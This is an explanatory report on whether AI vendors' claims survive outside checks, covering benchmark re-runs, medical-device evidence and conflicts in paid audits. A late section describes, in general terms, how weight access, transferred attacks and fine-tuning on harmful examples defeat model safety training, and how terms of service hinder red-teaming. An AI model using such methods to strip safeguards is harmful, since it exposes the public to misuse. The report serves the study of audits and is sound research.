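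In the same collection, 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to random variation, which the researchers didn't allow for, or to different settings, so they don't show that developers inflated half of their scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight included a test by a third party, and 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

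### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs for eight models. Each was the best-performing model it had tested from a different developer.

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI's run | Difference | Standard error of Epoch AI's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
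| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. But a difference generally has to be about twice the standard error to count as significant, which here means 4 to 6 points, so a developer could have added three points to any of these scores without Epoch AI's test detecting it.

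Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 0.7 points. If each reported score were equally likely to be higher or lower, the chance of six or more being higher would be about 14%. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Excluding that figure, six of seven were higher, and the chance of six or more would be about 6%. Developers may therefore choose slightly favourable settings, but the evidence for this is weak and the effect is only a question or two out of 198.

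Epoch AI found a larger mismatch for a model outside this comparison, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic reported a score of 65%, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs of the test, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts.

The eight developers' GPQA scores count as confirmed to within a few points. Re-runs are most likely to agree on benchmarks like this one, with short questions and fixed answers. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature (a setting for randomness) for one open model, its GPQA score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

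### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher hours or days to solve. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). With a few hundred problems, scores like these have standard errors of only 2 or 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

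Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing time, and run the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The model had changed as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize, which runs a different reasoning benchmark, also found that the released o3 performed significantly worse than the December preview.

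No one has shown that OpenAI's figure was false, but outsiders can't test it because they couldn't run the preview model or reproduce the test conditions. The figure was a poor guide for customers, since the product they received solved fewer than half as many problems in Epoch AI's test.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who contributed didn't know about the arrangement. Despite the funding, Epoch AI published a score that embarrassed OpenAI, but the early access gave OpenAI a chance to prepare that its competitors lacked.

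### Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025). That score put Llama 4 second on the leaderboard, but the model people could download was a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

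LMArena then ranked the released version of Meta's Maverick model 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting, so part of its success came from how it presented its answers.

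Meta's score of 1417 was real, but it applied only to a version of Maverick that Meta called "experimental" and that customers couldn't get. Meta denied artificially boosting its results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them. Maverick's GPQA score held up better, with Epoch AI's run coming within three points of Meta's figure.

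### The "Leaderboard Illusion" study

The Llama 4 dispute drew attention to how companies used Chatbot Arena before a launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before Llama 4's release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. LMArena didn't require companies to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

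Private testing can inflate a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating includes some luck because it depends on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several ratings tends to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error on those two scores, about 20 points each way, overlap. The gap is therefore ordinary noise, but a company would benefit from that noise by submitting many variants and keeping the best. With margins of that size, the highest score among 27 identical copies of a model would on average be about 20 points above the model's true rating.

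LMArena's better argument is that a lucky rating doesn't last, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes move its rating back towards the true value. LMArena estimates that a company gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain then shrinks to zero. It also objects that the researchers' larger estimates come from a simulation in which they chose the amount of variation. The paper's own figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

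If the variants really differ, choosing the best one means choosing a model that Arena voters prefer, which LMArena considers a benefit of private testing. But the public sees only the winner's score. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply didn't address this, and that hiding the other scores gives companies an incentive to game the system. LMArena says it publishes scores only for publicly available models, but it had published one for Meta's experimental version.

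The study also argues that companies with more models on the site collect more of its questions and votes, which they can train on. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Those win rates come from a separate 500-question test scored by an AI judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be much smaller.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and thought LMArena showed its models to users too rarely. LMArena says that any developer may test privately and that it helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It promised to state this policy more clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. That rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants but not Google's 10.

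### Re-runs of 2026 models

The closest match for a 2026 model is again on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measured 96.3% and 96.1% at two effort settings. Both differences from OpenAI's figure are less than one question is worth. Both organisations also list 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but OpenAI may have copied that figure from a leaderboard.

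OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, confirmed that score for Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the standard harness that ARC Prize offers to every developer, Astra's best score was 62.7%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can use those memory features.

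OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is less reliable. The launch page lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, a difference of about 92 points, but Astra used OpenAI's memory features while Sol used the standard harness. OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with similar features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The improvement is still large when both models are tested the same way, at about 55 points with the standard harness and about 62 with OpenAI's features.

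OpenAI also chose the best of several runs. Forlini reported that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The final figure matches ARC Prize's result two settings below maximum, which was higher. OpenAI says on the page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

Other numbers changed after the page first appeared. Forlini found that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, then rose again. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said most results vary by a few points between runs and it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates.

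Outsiders can't check the hallucination rate, because it comes from an internal OpenAI benchmark, as do several of the safety results on the same page. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items.

Sometimes it isn't clear which model a score describes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, and that the older model's answers counted toward the score. Vals AI published two sets of scores. One included the older model's answers, which is closer to what a customer would experience. The other treated every refusal as a failure, which is closer to what Fable 5 would do alone.

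### Why a reproducible score may not predict usefulness at work

If a model saw some of the test questions during training, a re-run will reproduce the inflated score. Even without that problem, the test may have little in common with a customer's work. OpenAI published scores for five models on both GPQA Diamond and AutomationBench, which simulates tasks in business software:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AutomationBench |
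|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 17.4% |

The GPQA scores differ by at most 3.4 points, or about seven questions. A buyer who chose Sol over Fable 5.1 for its higher GPQA score would have got a model that did much worse on the simulated office tasks.

AutomationBench is a simulation with goals written in advance. ARC Prize says its own benchmark "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Benchmark scores also leave out the time people at work have to spend explaining what they want, checking the result and fixing mistakes.

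A randomised field experiment can measure how a product changes real work. The MASAI breast-screening trial, for example, found that AI reduced radiologists' workload without making screening worse. Researchers couldn't have learned this by scoring the software on a fixed set of mammograms, because the result depended on how radiologists used it. MASAI tested a specialised product, so its results don't show how useful Astra or Claude is. To measure that, an employer could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without the model, then compare the total time taken, including corrections. Someone who didn't know which tasks had used AI could grade the finished work.

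## How often vendor claims hold up

Outsiders have now checked claims about writing detectors, weapons scanners, hiring software, hospital alarms, legal research tools and general-purpose AI models. The table sorts 22 of those claims by verdict.

| Claim | Who checked | Verdict | Main reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Copilot can summarise and draft documents | National Advertising Division | Confirmed | – |
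| Pangram: its detector rarely flags human writing | Jabarian and Imas; Epoch AI | Confirmed | – |
| Epic, revised sepsis model: AUC of 0.83–0.86 | Researchers at four health systems | Confirmed | – |
| ScreenPoint: AI can do much of the second radiologist's reading | Swedish randomised trial | Confirmed | – |
| Eight AI developers: scores on GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | Confirmed | – |
| Three AI-text detectors: they catch AI writing | Jabarian and Imas; Epoch AI | Narrowed | Writers can disguise AI text |
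| Epic, original sepsis model: AUC of 0.76–0.83 | Several hospitals | Narrowed | Different patients and definitions of sepsis |
| pymetrics: its models meet the four-fifths rule | Northeastern University; Bommasani and colleagues | Narrowed | Pooled data hid gaps in some jobs |
| HireVue: an audit found its assessments fair | ORCAA | Narrowed | The audit covered one kind of assessment |
| LexisNexis: "100% hallucination-free" citations | Stanford University | Narrowed | Real cases cited for things they don't say |
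| Meta: Maverick scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena | LMArena | Narrowed | Customers got a different version |
| Workado: 98% accuracy in spotting AI text | The students who built the model | Contradicted | Customers' text was not academic |
| Cox Media Group: ads based on overheard speech | FTC | Contradicted | The service used no voice data |
| IntelliVision: among the most accurate on the market | US standards institute | Contradicted | Not in the top 100 |
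| Evolv: its scanner detects all weapons | University of Southern Mississippi | Contradicted | It missed large knives |
| Humantic AI and Crystal: CVs and LinkedIn profiles are interchangeable | Rhea and colleagues | Contradicted | Scores changed with the source |
| Epic, original model: spots hard cases before clinicians do | University of Michigan | Contradicted | Scores echoed doctors' own suspicions |
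| Thomson Reuters: answers "grounded in good law" | Stanford University | Contradicted | Some relied on overruled cases |
| Pieces: severe errors below 1 in 100,000 | Texas attorney general | Untestable | No published count of errors |
| A hiring vendor: features "not influenced by any biases" | Gerchick and colleagues | Untestable | Group sizes missing from the audit |
| Thomson Reuters: about 90% of answers accurate | Nobody outside the company | Untestable | Questions and grades unpublished |
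| OpenAI: o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Untestable | The tested version never came out |

Of the 22 claims, five held up, six held up only under narrower conditions, seven failed, and outsiders couldn't test the other four. So 13 of the 18 tested claims, or 72%, fell short at least partly.

### Why the table gives no failure rate

Investigators tend to investigate claims that already look doubtful, so it doesn't follow that 72% of all AI vendors' claims fall short.

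Suppose vendors make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Investigators examine half of the false ones, because those look suspicious, and 1% of the true ones. They therefore examine 50 false claims and 9 true ones, and find that 85% are false, even though only 10% of all the claims are.

The calculation is the same as for a detector's positive predictive value, so the result depends on how selective the investigators are. In this example they are 50 times as likely to examine a false claim as a true one. If they were only five times as likely, they would examine 5 false claims for every 9 true ones and find that 36% were false. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI claims, so the 72% can't be used to work out what share of all claims are false. Investigators would also be expected to find 72% if they picked claims at random and 72% of all claims fell short.

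The total also depends on how one divides the claims. Epic has three rows in the table, one in each of the first three verdicts, while the eight developers' benchmark scores share a single row. Giving each developer its own row would raise the number of confirmed claims from five to twelve.

### When vendors choose whether to take part

The opposite bias can arise when vendors are free to stay out of a test. LexisNexis, for example, withdrew from a published comparison of legal tools.

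A large and otherwise very good test of software for detecting diabetic eye disease had this problem. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 vendors to submit products, and eight agreed. The researchers ran the eight products on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. No vendor had trained its software on these images or could see how human graders had marked them.

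All eight products did at least as well as first-line human graders at finding the more serious stages of the disease, catching between 95.8% and 99.8% of cases. When milder cases that needed a referral were included, six of the eight passed the 85% standard that England's screening programme sets for human graders. The products differed much more in false alarms, flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits where the patient had no visible disease.

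These results don't show how the other 17 products would have done. The share of the 25 that would match human graders on serious disease could be anywhere from 32% (8 of 25), if none of the 17 would, to 100%, if all of them would. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some vendors may have stayed out because they feared poor results. Others may not have wanted to prepare a version that could run offline on the researchers' server.

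An earlier test was less favourable. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* (2021) reports that only one of seven algorithms, from five companies, matched human screeners. The software may well have improved since, but the results of the two tests aren't directly comparable, because two of the five companies, Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, were among the 17 that didn't take part in the London test.

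### How much accuracy drops on new data

Reviews that set criteria in advance for which studies to include, and count every study that meets them, avoid some of these problems. Several have compared how well medical imaging software performs on its developers' own data and on data from elsewhere.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 86 algorithms with published results of both kinds. Their findings depend heavily on how large a drop has to be before it counts:

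- 81% did at least slightly worse on outside data.
- 49% lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- 24% lost at least 0.10.

The "failure rate" is 81%, 49% or 24%, depending on what counts as failure. The 81% figure is the least informative, because about half of the algorithms would do slightly worse by chance even if their true accuracy were the same everywhere.

*Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) made the same comparison for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop. It fell by more than 10% in 22% of the studies, close to the 24% that Yu and colleagues found, although the two reviews may have measured the drop slightly differently.

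A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), found that all six models it examined did somewhat worse on outside data. That adds little, because if 81% of all models do worse, all six models in a sample would do worse 28% of the time. The review is more useful for showing that the largest drops were often in specificity, which means more false alarms.

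These reviews are limited as evidence about vendors because many of the algorithms were research projects that nobody sold, and because a vendor could accurately advertise the lower, external figure. The true drop may also be larger than the published one, since Yu and colleagues warn that researchers may not publish poor external results.

Two reviews of software that finds broken bones cover commercial products. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026), commercial products caught 77% of fractures and non-commercial ones caught 88%. Only 11 of the 44 studies tested a commercial product. All 11 used outside data and had no developer involvement, whereas some of the other studies used the developers' own data. The commercial products may therefore have scored lower mainly because their tests were harder.

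*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (2024) compared studies with and without industry funding. The funded studies had higher sensitivity (94% versus 89%) but lower specificity (86% versus 90%). A lower threshold for flagging a fracture would produce this pattern, and the margins of error overlap, so the comparison isn't good evidence that industry funding made the products look better.

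### How many medical products have published evidence

Other surveys count the products on the market that have any public evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) looked for studies in the agency's public documents. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for registered clinical trials.

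In Europe, a medical device needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU rules. Three surveys of mostly or only CE-marked products searched for peer-reviewed papers on them: *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025), and *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026). *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (2024) was stricter, counting only papers that described an external validation.

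| Survey | Products counted | What had to be public | Products that had it | Studies independent of the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 AI devices, US, to December 2025 | A registered trial | 2.5% | At most 2 of 34 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 AI devices, US, to August 2024 | A clinical performance study | 56% | – |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 AI devices, US, to 2023 | Details of a study | 53% | – |
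| Antonissen and colleagues (2025) | 173 radiology products, to March 2023 | A peer-reviewed paper | 66% | 45% of the newer papers |
| Ong and colleagues | 36 eye-imaging products | A peer-reviewed paper | 81% | About 37% |
| Antonissen and colleagues (2026) | 16 lung-scan products, to January 2025 | A peer-reviewed paper | 63% | 45% |
| *Public evidence on AI products* | 26 pathology products | A published external validation | 42% | – |

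The US lists overlap heavily, but the share of devices with evidence is 56% under one counting rule and 2.5% under another. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted a trial only if they could find a link to it on the FDA's page about the device, and they didn't search for unregistered studies. Of the 34 trials they found, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect result, 3 measured effects on hospital workflow, and 3 measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

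The count of three is best read as a minimum. The survey lists no single-country trials from outside the United States, so it appears to omit MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial of ScreenPoint's FDA-cleared software.

The evidence is thin partly because US rules seldom require more. According to Windecker and colleagues, 97% of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company doesn't necessarily have to run a clinical trial.

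In European radiology, the share of AI products with a peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% of 100 products in 2020 to 66% of 173 in 2023. Among the 85 products in both surveys, it rose from 39% to 81%, but this group excludes products that disappeared before the second survey, and those with little evidence may have been more likely to disappear. The share of papers independent of the vendor fell from 49% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

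The 45% is a share of papers, and a few popular products can account for many of those papers, so multiplying it by 66% does not give the share of radiology products with independent evidence. Among the eye-imaging products, one had 22 studies, eight had one each and seven had none.

Meanwhile, new products keep arriving. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (2026) reports 1,524 AI tools with FDA approval as of July 1, 2026. That is 167 more than Abulibdeh and colleagues counted seven months earlier, although their counting methods may differ.

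### Claims that fail and claims nobody has tested

Products without evidence may still work, so their share of the market is not a failure rate. If only 0.2% of devices have a trial that measured patient outcomes, the other 99.8% could still help patients. Some products without public evidence may also have been tested. EU law requires clinical evidence for a CE mark, but companies don't have to publish it, and US manufacturers may also have unpublished studies.

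The two rates use different denominators:

share of tested claims that fail = failed claims ÷ tested claims

share of claims nobody has tested = untested claims ÷ all claims

In the example of 1,000 claims, 50 of the 59 tested claims (85%) were false, and 941 claims (94%) were untested. The overall share of false claims could be anywhere from 5%, if every untested claim were true, to 99%, if every one were false.

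Most of the claims that get checked can hold up even when few claims are checked. For example, outsiders have checked few AI benchmark scores, but the eight that Epoch AI re-ran came within a few points of the reported results.

Recalls are a rough way to check whether missing evidence is linked to actual problems. Windecker and colleagues report that 43 of the 903 US devices had been recalled. By their counts, companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported performance study and 7.8% of those whose documents stated that there was none. This difference doesn't show that testing prevented recalls, because two-thirds of the recalled products included physical equipment, compared with about a quarter of the rest, and a recall over faulty equipment may have nothing to do with the AI.

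A random sample would give a much better answer. If someone tested 100 of the 1,000 claims in the example, chosen at random, they would expect to find about 10 false ones. They could then conclude that probably between 5% and 18% of the 1,000 claims were false. Nobody appears to have done this for AI vendors' claims. It would be expensive, and many vendors would have to cooperate.

### Which kinds of claim do best

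The claims that held up were mostly modest. All five confirmed claims in the first table describe a specific task, a score on a known test or a low rate of one kind of error. None of the absolute claims, such as Evolv's promise to detect all weapons and LexisNexis's "100% hallucination-free" citations, was confirmed, partly because one counterexample is enough to refute them.

Fairness claims did worse than accuracy claims. None of the three in the table was confirmed outright, although three is a very small sample. The London eye-screening test suggests that fairness claims can hold up if they are specific enough. Each product's detection rate for the more serious stages of disease typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, with somewhat larger gaps for older patients. But the false-alarm rate among people without visible disease varied across groups by between 0.5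 and 44 points, depending on the product. A vendor could therefore fairly claim equal detection of serious disease but might not be able to claim equal false-alarm rates.

The main problem with claims of real-world benefit is that few have been tested. Antonissen and colleagues found that only 31% of radiology products had any published evidence on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. None of the 60 studies of lung-scan software in the 2026 survey measured what happened to patients. ScreenPoint's randomised trial is a rare test of real-world benefit.

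These patterns are tentative because they rest largely on a non-random sample of 22 claims. The evidence that accuracy usually falls on new data is firmer, because reviewers counted the drops across dozens of studies by a stated rule. But those reviews cover medical images, and the size of the drop could be quite different for hiring software or legal research tools.

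## How payment, access and publication rights affect an audit

Evolv paid for a test of its weapons scanner and edited the report. Pymetrics also paid for an audit of its hiring software, but left the auditors free to publish bad results. Cases like these can't show how much payment matters, because the companies, auditors and contracts all differed. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India that randomly determined which factories could choose their own auditors.

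### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting factories to commission yearly audits. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who had to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. In theory, the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

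Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They randomly placed about half of the factories in a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
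- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. Late in the experiment, the engineers re-measured pollution at a sample of factories in both groups so the researchers could check the auditors' reports against the new measurements.

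| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, when re-measured | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it). Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore came largely from the firms' incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

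Factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average also depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping them shrank the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

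Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much of the effect was due to central payment alone. They have weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus. Auditors in the new system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonus began, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

The 80% figure may not carry over to AI audits. The old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt, so it had a lot of room to improve, and nobody has measured how often AI auditors misreport. Pollution also has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, and the engineers typically returned within about ten days of the auditor's visit. A second AI auditor might find that the vendor had changed the product, or disagree with the first about what counts as an error. Factories also had more reason to fear an honest report than employers do under New York's hiring law, which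 sets no pass mark. The regulator in Gujarat had cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment.

The experiment gives good reason to distrust audits where the company chooses the auditor, the two negotiate the fee, and no one else checks the auditor's work. Most of the audits of AI products described so far met at least the first two conditions.

### What each level of access lets an auditor test

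Even an honest auditor can miss a problem for lack of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which only lets auditors query the system, from white-box access to the model's internal workings. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how a company built and deployed the system, such as its training data, documents and internal test results. The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of access.

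| What the auditor gets | Claims the auditor could test | Claims the auditor couldn't test |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Accuracy on a modest number of new items | What data the company trained on |
| A programming interface (API) | Error rates over thousands of items | That a failure never happens |
| Internal data and logs | Error rates among real users; size of the training data | Resistance to attacks nobody has tried yet |
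| Model weights | That training removed a dangerous ability | That the company follows its safety procedures |
| Staff and documents | That the company did the tests it describes | How well the product performs |

An API lets an auditor's software query the model automatically, which makes large tests practical. Some APIs also reveal the probabilities behind each word the model chooses, which can help an auditor design attacks. But no test can cover more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. With black-box access, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if the company later removes the filter or sells the model without it.

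Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An auditor who has them can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. For image-recognition models, this finds weaknesses much more effectively than unguided searching. Withholding weights from auditors doesn't necessarily stop attackers, since researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model and then reused them.

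The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this almost completely undid a language model's safety training. A company could therefore be right that its model "won't" explain how to make a weapon but wrong that it "can't", and an auditor who only chats with the model would struggle to tell which is the case.

Inspecting a model's internal state can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A thousand sample conversations might miss the problem. Finding that the model's internal state doesn't represent whether the user is liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence, because the model would need that information to pander. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

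The kind of access an auditor gets can matter more than the amount. The academics who audited pymetrics read its source code but didn't have the results for real applicants, which later revealed racial gaps in particular jobs. The case supports the view that outputs can reveal more than code. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and "always" does go too far. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the outputs show how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who has documents but can't run the product falls below that minimum.

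Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having them develop tests on a mock version of the model for the company to run on the real one. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Embedded assessors do a version of this, working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Leaks remain possible, but companies already run a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

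### Terms of service that deter outside tests

Researchers without a contract may break a product's rules by testing it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. For example, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help with fraud has to ask it for that help, which looks to the company like misuse. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and other researchers feared lawsuits.

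According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by studying milder problems or by sharing serious findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. If it is common, the published tests will contain the least information about the most dangerous failures.

Some companies run access programmes for selected researchers, but the company decides whom to admit, and applicants who know its employees seem to have an advantage. Longpre and colleagues instead propose two protections:

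- A legal safe harbour, under which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws.
- A technical safe harbour, under which the company promises not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing such work.

One objection to safe harbours is that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching in advance protects the company better but could exclude researchers with no institution behind them. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice.

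Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers in the 2024 study offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that helps organisations work with outside security researchers, published a standard statement authorising good-faith AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the statement builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. That policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. HackerOne's statement could protect researchers from both, but only at companies that adopt it.

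In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that accepts outside reports of safety risks even when they don't involve a conventional security flaw. This gives researchers somewhere to send their findings, which isn't the same as a right to publish them.

### Who controls publication

Auditors under contract usually get better access than outsiders, but they may have to give up some control over the results. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence what assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

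A company has good reasons to read a draft audit, since it may spot factual errors or details that would help an attacker. Under its contract, pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problems before the auditors published them. Vals AI went further and let legal software vendors withdraw after it had tested their products.

A company's right to withhold audit reports can make even an honest, accurate report misleading. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of passing any one audit, and the company commissions four from different auditors. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the company can withhold the failing reports, the public will probably see only a pass.

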